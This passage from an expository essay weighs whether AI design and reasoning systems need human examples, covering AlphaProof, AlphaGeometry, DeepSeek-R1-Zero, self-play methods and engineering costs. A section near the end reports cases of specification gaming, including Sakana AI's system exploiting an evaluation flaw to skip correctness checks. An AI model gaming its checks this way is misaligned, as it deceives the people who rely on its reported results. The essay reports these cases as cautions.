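| Yan and colleagues, RA-CAD | Existing descriptions and CAD programs | No valid designs |
| Li and colleagues, ReCAD | People's CAD models, rewritten by GPT-4o | 4.8% invalid, with three times the median shape error of the full system |
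| Zhang and colleagues, Besiege | Machines designed by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Worse than with both stages |
| Huang and colleagues, SAFTAC | Existing circuits and corrections by GPT-5.4 | Not among the training variants compared |
| Kabisov and colleagues, CADENA | Programs from a rule-based generator | Not among the main results |

RA-CAD fits the zero-signal account best. Without the supervised stage, in which the model learns by imitation, 100% of its outputs were invalid. With that stage alone, 90% were invalid, and adding reinforcement learning and the loop of criticism and rewriting cut this to 1%. The account may not be the whole explanation, though. RA-CAD's F1 term can in principle give different scores to two programs that both fail to run, so its rewards need not all have been equal.

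In ReCAD, by contrast, fewer than 5% of designs were invalid after reinforcement learning alone, so the model clearly had successes to learn from. But many of the programs it wrote built the wrong shape. The median shape error was 107, compared with 85 after the supervised stage alone and 34 after both stages.

The design language probably explains much of the contrast. ReCAD's model writes Python with a few simple drawing functions, and its base model was pre-trained on plenty of Python. RA-CAD uses a specialised sequence of CAD commands. Both teams also tested GPT-4o, with a few examples in the prompt and descriptions from the same source. In RA-CAD's test, 63% of GPT-4o's designs were invalid, compared with only 15% in ReCAD's. The teams prepared their test data differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a familiar notation can partly replace demonstrations, much as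 simpler controls did in Minecraft. In the Besiege study, language models also did much better when they attached each block to a named face of another block than when they had to write coordinates.

It is unclear whether SAFTAC needed its supervised stages. Its base model, Qwen3-8B, already met all the specifications in 27.4% of attempts. At that rate, all eight attempts in a group would fail only about 8% of the time on a task of average difficulty. Success rates surely varied between tasks, but reinforcement learning could probably have begun without the extra examples. The full training raised the success rate to 71.4%, compared with 55.5% for Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest commercial model in the test. Huang and colleagues compared the base model, models from the supervised stages and the full system, but did not test reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model.

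None of the five studies trained a design model from random weights. Even the runs labelled "reinforcement learning only" began with a model pretrained on an enormous amount of human text and code. Comparing these runs with the full systems therefore shows what further examples in the right format add to that pretraining. Those sets of examples were large, from about 10,000 machines in the Besiege study to material drawn from about 90,000 CAD models in ReCAD. In RA-CAD and ReCAD, the reward also compares each design with a reference, so examples still define success during reinforcement learning.

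### Do the examples have to come from people?

Gemini designed all the machines in the Besiege examples and the simulator filtered them, so the team could collect nearly 10,000 without recording any players. Training on these examples is still a form of distillation from Gemini, which itself learned from human writing.

The source of the examples also seems to affect which designs a model reaches through practice. In the Besiege study, reinforcement learning improved the best machine the model could find within a fixed number of attempts, but the average score didn't always rise. The model adjusted supports, positions and angles, but rarely tried a different kind of mechanism, and its outputs became less varied as training went on. A small group of people who tried the same tasks often went back and redesigned a machine completely. Zhang and colleagues got better results from a version of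 GRPO that gives more weight to a group's best attempt than to its average. That suits design, because an engineer needs only one good machine.

CADENA comes closest to avoiding human designs in its supervised stage. Its examples come from a program that combines valid operations at random, such as extruding, drilling holes and rounding edges, and runs them to produce a shape. As with AlphaTensor's synthetic demonstrations, making a problem from its solution is much easier than solving it. Because the program produces every intermediate state, it can pair a half-built part and its target with the correct next operation. The team generated almost 20 million such steps. People still chose the operations and wrote the rules for combining them.

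Reinforcement learning then used about 4,000 shapes from existing collections of parts. Some had no CAD program, so they couldn't serve as demonstrations, but the model could still practice on them because computing the reward requires only the target shape. On MCB, a collection of mechanical parts, the average overlap with the target rose from 75.2% after the supervised stage to 88.2% after reinforcement learning, and invalid designs fell from 12% to 0.7%.

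CADENA also beat earlier systems on MCB, where the best of them had an average overlap of 75.8%. Those systems differ from CADENA in training data, method and size, so the result doesn't show that generated examples are better than human ones. No study here trained the same model on both. The generator's examples also prepared CADENA better for some kinds of part than others. On gears and bearings, it did slightly worse than CADFit, a program that uses optimisation to fit CAD operations directly to the target.

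Rebuilding a shape is unusually well suited to generated exercises because the input includes the target shape. A random program works as an exercise even if its shape would be useless as a part. Designing from a written request is harder to practise this way because the examples have to connect a phrase like "a bracket for a 20-millimetre pipe" with a shape that does the job, and random combinations of operations don't provide that connection. RA-CAD and ReCAD got it from written descriptions of existing parts.

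## Can language models learn mathematics and programming without human examples?

Mathematics and programming are good places to try removing human examples because a computer can check every step of a formal proof or run a program against a set of tests. AlphaGeometry learned to solve olympiad geometry problems from proofs that another program had generated. The other strong systems, including several whose developers advertise "zero data", all began with a network trained on human text.

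### AlphaProof: AlphaZero with a proof checker

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the mathematics system most similar to AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which each step is a command called a *tactic*. For example, to prove that "P and Q" implies "Q and P", one tactic takes "P and Q" as an assumption. Another splits the goal into Q and P, each of which follows from the assumption. Lean checks the complete proof and rejects it if anything is missing.

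*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) treats formal proof as a one-player game. The state is the list of assumptions and remaining goals, an action is a tactic, and the agent loses one point for each tactic. When a goal splits, only the longest branch counts toward the score. The agent loses seven points for branches of three and seven tactics but five for two branches of five, so it gains by dividing a proof evenly.

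A network with 3 billion weights generates tactics and predicts how many steps remain, and a tree search tries the tactics in Lean. Because a tactic can be almost any line of text, the search considers only a sample from the network, as in AlphaTensor. When a goal splits into parts, the search favours the one that looks hardest, because every part must be proved.

Every game of chess starts from the same position, but AlphaProof needed a large supply of different problems. The team fine-tuned Google's Gemini model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into Lean. It translated each problem in many ways, producing about 80 million statements. The translations were often wrong. On 50 olympiad problems, the final translator got 60% right at the first attempt. These errors did little harm, because AlphaProof could still train on a mistranslated problem. It tried to prove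 some statements and disprove others, and could learn from success at either.

A "matchmaker" program prioritised new statements and those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time, and it allowed longer searches after failures. In self-play, an evenly matched opponent provides a suitable level of difficulty.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on variants of the problem before answering. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of these variants, such as simpler or more general versions. On 258 past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), AlphaProof solved 33.2% with two minutes of search per problem on one TPU and 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search. With 500 TPU-days of the extra training per problem, it solved 58.3%.

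Experts translated the five non-geometry problems from the 2024 IMO into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them after two to three days of extra training on each. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal.

### What did AlphaProof learn from people?

AlphaProof used human examples at every stage:

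- Pre-training used about 300 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of public code and mathematical text.
- Fine-tuning used about 300,000 pairs of a proof state and the tactic a person had chosen there. They came from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs.
- During reinforcement learning, 10% of each training batch still came from Mathlib. The other 90% came from AlphaProof's own proofs and disproofs.
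- The translator learned from about 2,500 problems that experts had put into Lean by hand, plus many more examples that Gemini generated.

As in AlphaZero, even the reinforcement learning stage used a supervised loss, since the network learned to predict the tactics in the proofs it had found.

In *NanoProof*, Kripner and Straka (2026) present a small open system similar to AlphaProof. They consider the initial supervised stages, which use human examples, necessary because writing valid and varied tactics is hard in itself. Random text is almost never a valid tactic, so an untrained network would face the same exploration problem as an untrained Minecraft player.

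Kripner and Straka trained NanoProof on 10 billion tokens of text and 258,000 human proof steps, then had it practise on about 97,000 machine-translated problems. It solved 50.8% of MiniF2F, a test made up of competition problems, using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing power. They also tried adding 64 million tokens of Lean code from public projects before the fine-tuning, but saw no improvement.

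Neither project shows how much the human proofs contributed. AlphaProof's training curves start from a network already fine-tuned on human proofs, so they show what practice added but not whether it would have worked without the proofs. Kripner and Straka lacked the computing power to test most parts of their system separately.

Newer provers use more human text. Kripner and Straka report that Seed-Prover, which is built on a large language model, solved 99.6% of MiniF2F. According to *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), two other Lean systems, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, each solved all 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for undergraduates. It is unclear whether small search-based provers could match large language models if both had equal computing power.

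### How did AlphaGeometry avoid human proofs?

Many geometry proofs depend on adding something to the figure. To prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, we can add the midpoint D of BC, which divides the triangle into two matching halves. The statement doesn't mention D, so someone has to think of it. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, found a way to generate millions of examples of this step:

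1. Build a random figure from points, lines and circles.
2. Use a deduction program to derive every fact it can about the figure.
3. For each fact, trace back which parts of the figure its proof needed.
4. If the proof used a point that isn't needed to state the fact, label that point as something the solver must add.

Nearly a billion random figures gave about 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, and about 9% of the proofs needed a point added to the figure. A language model learned from these proofs, starting from random weights. To solve a new problem, the deduction program runs until it can deduce nothing more, the model suggests an addition to the figure, and the deduction program runs again.

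Trinh and colleagues tested different sources of suggestions with the same deduction program on 30 olympiad problems:

| Source of suggestions | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 15 |
| Rules of thumb designed by people | 18 |
| Model trained on generated proofs | 25 |

Generated examples fairly clearly outperformed human rules of thumb here. The result is weaker evidence about human text, because GPT-4 had no special training for the task and is now an old model.

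AlphaGeometry's language model learned without human demonstrations, so it meets the first reading of "without supervised components". It doesn't meet the second, because all of its training was supervised. People also wrote the deduction rules and chose the ways to build a figure. The method needs a domain where a program can derive many interesting facts from random starting points. Even within olympiad geometry, a quarter of the problems that Trinh and colleagues considered couldn't be expressed in the system's language.

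### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: practice without worked solutions

Most mathematics isn't written in Lean, but a program can still compare a final answer with the known one. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this kind of check to train a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without showing it worked solutions. They started from the pre-trained DeepSeek-V3 Base and went straight to reinforcement learning with GRPO. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed a simple format that separated reasoning from answer.

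On the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. The initial 15.6% came from pre-training, so the model already had some successes to learn from.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. It also did poorly at other tasks, such as general writing. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the team therefore began with a few thousand examples of reasoning in a readable, conversational style. Reinforcement learning followed, then another round of examples and more reinforcement learning:

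| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after the first examples | R1 after its first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese olympiad (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Programming contests (Codeforces rating) | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions (IF-Eval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

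After its first round of reinforcement learning, R1, the version trained with examples, scored 4 to 14 points lower than R1-Zero on the mathematics and science tests, but it did better in programming contests and much better at following instructions. Guo and colleagues had suspected that human ways of reasoning would restrict what a model explores. The mathematics scores are consistent with this but don't prove it, because R1's training also encouraged it to stick to one language, and the two training runs may have differed in length.

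So the human examples mainly helped the model communicate, and did little for its mathematical reasoning. A reward for correct answers is the same whether the reasoning is in English, Chinese or a mixture. Readable writing depends on human conventions, so a system has to learn it from people.

### Can a model set its own exercises?

R1-Zero had no worked solutions, but it still practised on questions that came with correct answers. Several newer methods remove those too.

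In *Absolute Zero*, a single model invents programming tasks and solves them, while another program runs the code to check both the tasks and the answers. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two copies of a model. The Challenger earns rewards for setting tasks that the Solver can only just manage, and the Solver earns rewards for solving them. In *SPIRAL*, a model plays tic-tac-toe, simplified poker and a negotiation game against itself, and the researchers then test whether it has improved at other kinds of reasoning. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* describes an agent that inserts bugs into real software and then learns to repair them.

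| System | Who sets the task? | What checks the answer? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The model itself | A program that runs the code | Beat models that had practised on tens of thousands of human-chosen questions |
| R-Zero | The Challenger | Labels the system generates itself | Up 6.49 points in mathematics and 7.54 in general reasoning, compared with the base model (Qwen3-4B) |
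| SPIRAL | A copy of the model, as opponent | The rules of the game | Up to 10% better on eight reasoning tests, and ahead of a model that imitated 25,000 expert games |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The agent, by inserting bugs | Software tests that the agent proposes | Up 10.4 and 7.8 points on two sets of software repairs, and ahead of training on human data throughout |

SPIRAL's result compares self-play with imitation fairly directly but, like the AlphaGo Zero experiment, doesn't test imitation as a starting point for practice.

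These gains could continue with more training or level off, and the reported totals aren't enough to tell which. Self-play SWE-RL stayed ahead of the system trained on human data throughout its run, which is encouraging, but a lead can last after both systems have stopped improving. Further gains could also depend on where the labels come from. Running a faulty program can expose the fault, but a model that marks its own mathematics may reward a mistake and learn to repeat it.

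"Zero data" in these projects means no new human examples at this stage of training. The models have already learned from a huge amount of human text. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, for example, starts from the instruction-following model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and improves it with self-play alone. Self-play SWE-RL also needs real software, written by people, to put its bugs in. A model already trained on Python and arithmetic can generate reasonable exercises, whereas one with random weights would at first produce noise.

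### Self-play from random weights

Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, tested whether useful exercises can emerge from that noise. They trained two networks from random weights, a generator that writes short programs and a learner that predicts the programs' output one byte at a time. The programming language has only a few instructions, and every possible program in it runs, which avoids the invalid outputs that were a problem for the design systems in the last section.

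The difficult part was the generator's reward. If it earned points for output that was hard to predict, it could simply produce random bytes, which are impossible to predict and teach nothing. The team instead used, apart from a rescaling,

reward = | gradient of the learner's loss on the new output · recent change in the learner's weights |

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results, so the reward is large when the lists align. Output that the learner has mastered produces almost no gradient, and random bytes produce a gradient unrelated to what the learner has been learning, so both receive little reward. The highest rewards go to programs that extend something the learner has recently made progress on. The generator also imitates its own most successful programs, with a KL penalty for moving too far from the distribution of random programs.

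The team then measured how well the learner predicted real text, images, speech, music, computer code and DNA, none of which had been in its training data. Its predictions improved steadily as self-play used more computing power. The learner could also learn simple tasks from examples in its input, such as reversing a string or adding two numbers.

Programs chosen by self-play improved the learner much faster than random programs from the same language. The team found no Fibonacci or geometric sequences in a sample of 164 million random programs, while the generator had produced both by round 512. New learners also did better when trained on the output of later generators than on that of earlier ones, so the exercises kept getting more useful during the run. But for predicting text and code, sentences from artificial grammars designed by people worked better than self-play.

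Ordinary training also needed less data after self-play. A network that began with the learner's weights needed 421 million tokens of image data before it stopped improving, compared with 588 million from random weights. For sound, the figures were 320 million and 496 million. By the end of training, the difference in prediction quality had narrowed considerably.

This method is far from replacing human text. The networks had fewer than 25 million weights, and AlphaProof's is at least 120 times as large. Predicting the next byte of a proof is also much easier than finding a proof. And self-play can't teach facts about the world, since a learner can't find out from program output which year a bridge opened. Cowsik and colleagues say they don't see the method as a replacement for natural data. They also used some natural data themselves, choosing settings such as the learning rate with web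 text and DNA.

### Does practice add abilities or sharpen old ones?

If strong language models have to start from human text, it matters whether reinforcement learning can take them beyond it. The dispute centres on a measure called *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. For a model that succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

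Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one 30% of the time and the hard one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easy one 90% of the time and never solves the hard one.

| Attempts (k) | Base model, easy problem | Base model, hard problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 8 | 94% | 15% | 55% | 50% |
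| 256 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 50% |

The trained model does much better with one attempt, but the base model overtakes it by the eighth attempt. After training, the model solves one problem more reliably but no longer solves another.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found this pattern in real models by comparing them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems at small k, while the base models solved more at large k. The base models could also already produce the kinds of solutions that the trained models gave. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve, but found that distillation from a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

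High values of k can make a base model look more capable than it is, though. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the correct answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time.

Some researchers dispute this conclusion. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), Liu and colleagues argue that longer reinforcement learning does extend what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of the base model. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check decides the reward.) *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Training made a noticeable fraction of them solvable, but as it continued, the model failed more and more problems that it used to solve. A model's overall score can therefore fall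 even while it is learning to solve new problems.

But 256 failures don't prove that a problem was beyond the base model. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Some of the "new" abilities may therefore have already been present in the base model, with training making them more reliable.

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to problems that the base model seldom solves, where training may commit the model to a wrong approach before it has produced a correct one. In the example above, all eight attempts in a group at the hard problem fail 85% of the time, so this could easily happen. If this explanation is right, more attempts per problem or better protection of rare approaches might prevent much of the loss.

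*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports the sharpening view. It reports that reinforcement learning changed which outputs the models favoured but did not reshape how they internally represent arithmetic errors. This is a narrow test, and the result might not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

Reinforcement learning in general isn't limited to making existing solutions more likely, since AlphaZero started from random weights. AlphaProof is an intermediate case, because it started from human text and then practised with search for about 80,000 TPU-days. Hubert and colleagues report that the final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with 300 simulations each. Earlier versions from the same training run couldn't reach that level even with far more search, which is hard to explain if practice only made existing solutions more likely.

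## Could future agents design complex systems without supervised learning?

AlphaProof started by learning from human proofs, then went well beyond what it had learned from them. Some researchers expect later systems to skip this first step, even outside mathematics. Others think human knowledge will have to come first, either as examples or as structure built into the program. Nobody has built these systems yet, but we can test the arguments against four things that make engineering hard: slow evaluation, inaccurate simulators, unclear requirements and parts that affect one another.

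### The case for learning from experience

David Silver led the research behind AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that AI has used up, or soon will use up, most of the human data that could still improve a strong system. They add that this data doesn't contain new theorems or technologies, and that a fixed method for generating synthetic examples would help only until the learner outgrew it. They want agents to generate data by acting, so that the data improves as the agent does.

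They also argue that human data limits how capable an agent can become, partly because an agent that imitates people copies their mistakes. An agent trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond both explanations by running experiments.

Human judgement can also limit how good an agent's designs become. If an expert scores a design just by looking at it, the agent gets no extra reward when the design is better than the expert realises. Silver and Sutton therefore want *grounded rewards*, which measure what an action leads to. A grounded reward for a cake could come from someone who has eaten it, but not from an expert who has only read the recipe. For a new material, they give the example of a score based on simulated measurements such as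 tensile strength.

The ceiling on imitation matters less for hybrid pipelines, since AlphaGo Master and AlphaStar both imitated people first and then surpassed nearly all of them. Silver and Sutton claim only that imitation "in isolation" falls short. Their leading example, AlphaProof, started with about 100,000 human proofs, by their count, before it generated 100 million more. Their essay therefore supports more practice much more strongly than it supports removing the human examples. The ceiling on rewards is more serious, because practice only brings an agent closer to whatever earns the most reward.

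### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver's London startup, Ineffable Intelligence, wants to remove the examples as well. It aims to build a "superlearner", which its announcement with Google Cloud (2026) describes as having "the ability to endlessly discover knowledge and skills, without relying on human data". In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that this was Europe's largest seed investment ever.

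In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Huang and Lin describe the method from the perspective of the investor Sequoia Capital: "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent learns from the consequences of its actions in "a world built to teach it". They cite AlphaGo Zero as evidence and credit the removal of human pre-training with raising the program's Elo rating from about 3,700 to over 5,000.

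That comparison overstates the effect, because the lower rating belongs to AlphaGo Lee, which also had an older network design. AlphaGo Master, which used the new design but began training on human games, was rated only 327 Elo points below AlphaGo Zero.

Constantin (2026), in *The Ineffable Intelligence cofounders who did not found it*, reported in September that the company was ten months old and had no product. Neither the investors' account nor the Google Cloud announcement includes an experimental result, so the case still rests on Silver's earlier work. Some of that work is evidence against it. AlphaStar, which three of the company's six new "cofounders" worked on with Silver, did far worse in tests without human data.

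### Is the world too big to simulate?

Ineffable plans to have its agents learn inside simulated worlds. Sutton co-wrote the essay but doubts that any simulation is good enough. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry's fix for running out of data is 'a big mistake'* quotes him as saying, "The world is infinitely complex, and any simulation of it is like, microscopic." He also said, "There's no way we can have synthetic data for other people's minds."

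This rests on the *big world hypothesis*, which Sutton developed with his former student Khurram Javed. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it as the idea that in many decision problems the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than its environment. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that an agent can't store everything and has to choose what to take in, keep and discard. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) formalizes the hypothesis by treating the agent as a computation running inside the environment, so the environment always has greater capacity. For example, a computer in a factory can't hold a complete simulation of the factory, because the factory includes the computer.

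Sutton and Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that an agent's approximations of the world need continual updating. In Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), Sutton proposes a design in which every component learns continually.

An agent that learns to design water pumps in a simulator and then stops learning knows only the kinds of wear that the programmers modelled. An agent of Sutton's kind could also learn from customers' pumps that fail, for example because of sand in the water, and change the next design.

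The same work on zero-shot learning describes an opposing view, in which large models approximate reality more and more accurately. An agent trained in a good enough learned simulator could then work in the real world without further training.

Sutton is surely right that simulators leave things out, but an incomplete simulator can still be useful. A pump designer, for example, can ignore almost everything that a complete simulator would include. What it leaves out matters most when an agent searches millions of designs and finds the ones that perform well only because of those omissions. Learning from products in use is also slow when they last for decades, and unacceptable when it means waiting for bridges to collapse.

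### The case for human knowledge

Marcus objected that people had built in AlphaZero's search and network layout, and the same objection applies to both plans. He also argued in 2018 that AI would need more built-in structure, such as ways to represent objects and causes. Sutton took the opposite view in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, arguing that hand-built knowledge helps at first but general methods eventually overtake it as computing power grows.

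Later results support each of them in part. AlphaZero did not use Go's symmetries and MuZero did not use the rules in its search, yet neither was weaker than its predecessor. MuZero did keep the tree search, though. In matrix multiplication, random search using the flip, a human invention, matched or beat a system that had learned from experience.

An engineering agent would probably have more built in than AlphaZero, including equations for heat and airflow, the properties of steel and a catalogue of available parts. Marcus's argument is therefore a good reply to the claim that such an agent starts from nothing, but it doesn't show that the agent needs demonstrations.

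Supporters of pre-training argue that imitating people gives a model its first successes, which reinforcement learning can then build on. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put this case to Sutton in *Richard Sutton*. Patel added that these researchers also expect most future computing to go into learning from experience. They disagree with Sutton about where to start.

Sutton rejected even starting with text prediction. He argued that it has no goal and therefore no right answers, and that prior knowledge has to be about something that can turn out true or false. DeepSeek-R1-Zero seems to contradict him, since its developers added a goal after pre-training and it became much better at mathematics. When Patel raised similar successes, Sutton said that mathematics was different from the empirical world, which "has to be learned."

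He also said that starting from human knowledge needn't be bad, but that "in practice, it has always turned out to be bad". "Always" is too strong, because starting from human examples let the Minecraft agent solve a problem that random play had almost no chance of solving.

Patel's best argument for engineering came from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat safely, and nobody could work them all out alone. Each generation copies its elders and makes small changes. Sutton agreed, but called this "a small thing on top of basic trial-and-error learning".

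Engineers inherit a great deal from earlier designers, including alloys, standard bolts and rules about fire exits. Many of these came out of expensive or deadly failures, so existing designs contain the results of trials that new designers don't have to repeat. But existing designs can also preserve choices that made sense only with older materials or tools, and an agent without human habits might improve on those.

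### What would 4.9 million trials cost?

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its three-day run. If a design agent needed as many trials, they would take this long:

| One trial | One at a time | 10,000 at once |
|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds (synthesis of a 64-bit adder) | 5.6 years | 5 hours |
| 1 hour (a detailed simulation) | 560 years | 20 days |
| 1 week (a physical prototype) | 94,000 years | 9.4 years |

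The 4.9 million hours in the second row equal about 560 years. If an hour of simulation cost $5, the bill would be $24.5 million, or about 2% of Ineffable's first funding round. Hour-long simulations therefore don't rule out this much practice on a valuable problem, but prototypes do, because they would cost $4.9 billion at $1,000 each and few engineers could run 10,000 physical tests at a time.

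The 20-day estimate is optimistic in one respect because, with 10,000 simulations running at a time, the agent gets new results to learn from only 490 times. AlphaGo Zero updated its network 700,000 times while new games kept coming in.

The table also leaves out the simulations AlphaGo Zero ran to choose each move, which far outnumbered its games. An engineering agent that looks ahead this way needs a much faster substitute for the simulator.

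Nobody knows whether learning to design a jet engine from scratch would take 4.9 million trials, or far more or fewer. AlphaGo Zero's network overtook one trained only on human games within 24 hours, after about 1.6 million games of self-play. At an hour per trial, 1.6 million trials run one after another would take 183 years. A team that could run only 10,000 trials might stop long before practice from scratch caught up with imitation. Human examples are therefore more useful when trials are slow or expensive, even if practice from scratch would eventually produce better results.

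### What could reduce the number of trials?

Learned models, like those of MuZero and DreamerV3, could replace many of the real trials. AlphaDev predicted running times, so it had to measure fewer than 0.002% of its programs. At that rate, 4.9 million trials would need 98 real tests, which would take less than two years at a week each. But the saving would probably be much smaller for a pump designer, who can't check whether a pump will last ten years as easily as AlphaDev could check whether each program sorted correctly.

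Learned models also make mistakes, and an agent that practises inside one may learn to rely on those mistakes. A sensible remedy is to test the designs the agent rates highest in the real simulator, add the results to the model's training data and repeat. This concentrates the computationally intensive tests on the designs that the model may have overrated.

*Transfer*, the use of experience from earlier tasks, could spread the training trials across many designs. If 4.9 million trials prepared an agent to design 1,000 related pumps, that would be 4,900 trials per pump. AlphaChip's developers used earlier circuits in this way. But transfer can fail when a new task differs too much, as it did when researchers applied a reward derived from expert chip layouts to a very different chip.

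Better learning algorithms would also help, since they may well need far fewer trials than AlphaGo Zero did. Self-play pre-training has reduced the amount of data that small networks later need. But human examples also reduce the number of trials, and they can be combined with all these methods, so a developer who leaves them out for the sake of independence has to make up for them in some other way.

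Some delays will remain no matter how efficient learning becomes. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time, as in drug trials, and suggest that this could naturally slow AI's progress.

### How do optimisers exploit a faulty simulator?

Suppose many brackets are equally strong, but the simulator's estimates of their strength contain normally distributed random errors with a standard deviation of about 2%. An agent that picks the bracket with the highest estimate out of 100 will probably pick one whose estimate is too high. The expected error of the highest estimate is about 2.5 standard deviations, so the bracket seems about 5% stronger than it is. With 4.9 million brackets, the expected error rises to about 5.2 standard deviations, or about 10%.

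An agent can end up favoring designs that the simulation overrates without intending to cheat, and more searching makes this worse. Rerunning the simulation doesn't help if it repeats the same error. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse still, because after finding one overrated design, the agent tries more like it.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected many such cases from programs that evolve solutions by variation and selection. One program had to control the brakes that bring a landing aircraft to a stop on a carrier. It quickly found solutions with almost perfect scores. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, and it sometimes recorded them as zero. The simulator then scored the landing as gentle, when a real aircraft would have broken up and killed the pilot.

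Another researcher wanted virtual creatures that could walk. Evolution produced tall, rigid ones that fell over, because falling covered ground quickly. The physics was adequate here, but the score didn't measure what the researcher wanted.

The Japanese company Sakana AI had a similar problem in 2025. Its AI CUDA Engineer used language models to write faster programs for graphics processors, and the company announced some very large speedups. It later acknowledged that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which in some cases let programs avoid the correctness check.

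### Do human examples guard against this?

Human examples can help keep an agent from exploiting errors in its simulator. An agent that has imitated existing designs starts near products that engineers have built and measured, where people have usually been able to check the simulator against reality. A KL penalty then discourages the agent from moving far from those designs, though a large enough false reward can outweigh the penalty.

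Suppose ordinary designs score about 0, and one in a million designs from a policy that imitates people exploits a fault. Under the penalty formula with β = 1, the agent chooses such a design about 2% of the time if the fault adds 10 points, and 99.8% of the time if it adds 20. An overflow that turns a fatal force into zero could easily add 20 points.

A stronger penalty would stop this, but it would also stop real inventions. The formula assigns the same probability to an invention and an error if they have the same score and are equally unlike human work, so a further test of the design is needed to distinguish them.

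The Sakana case also shows that learning from people doesn't reliably prevent exploitation, since the language models had learned from human code. In the Besiege study, the model had imitated thousands of machines that passed the simulator's checks, but the researchers wrote rules against rolling or carrying the boulder.

So demonstrations reduce the risk mainly by keeping an agent close to familiar designs. A second simulator with different weaknesses, a few physical tests and a generous safety margin would reduce it more, and they also work for an agent that has never seen a human design. Engineers still have to decide what to test, so this approach also needs human input, though not in the form of example designs.

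### Which pump is better?

One pump costs $8,000 and lasts 10 years. Another costs $11,000 and lasts 15. If an extra year of service is worth w dollars to the buyer, the second pump is better when

5w > 3,000, or w > 600

Even perfect simulations of both pumps wouldn't reveal w, the value of an extra year of service, because it depends on the buyer. A city that finds it hard to close a road for repairs might value an extra year at $2,000, while a mine due to close in eight years would value it at nothing. PrefixRL similarly needed weights for an adder's area and delay.

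Large projects have many such choices, and the people involved often disagree. A hospital's nurses may want short walks between beds, its cleaners may want wide corridors, and its finance director may want a smaller building. Some requirements come up only after someone sees a design that breaks them. Users of AlphaEvolve spent months finding missing constraints this way, on problems much smaller than designing a hospital.

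Silver and Sutton's partial answer is to have a neural network combine measured signals into a reward, based on what the user asks for, and to correct the combination using the user's later feedback. They write that "a small amount of human data may facilitate a large amount of autonomous learning". This could work well for a fitness assistant, because it can change its advice the following week.

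A hospital's architect gets the most informative feedback after the building opens, when changes are expensive. Before then, feedback comes from simulations and from people looking at plans. Silver and Sutton argue that human-trained AI is limited because people judge its output in this way, before anyone has experienced the consequences. An engineering agent would have to accept some of that limitation or wait years for its rewards.

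Existing designs can help define the agent's reward, even if the agent never copies them. For example, successful hospitals are evidence of which compromises people accept. Researchers have already learned a reward function from expert chip layouts.

### What if every part affects the others?

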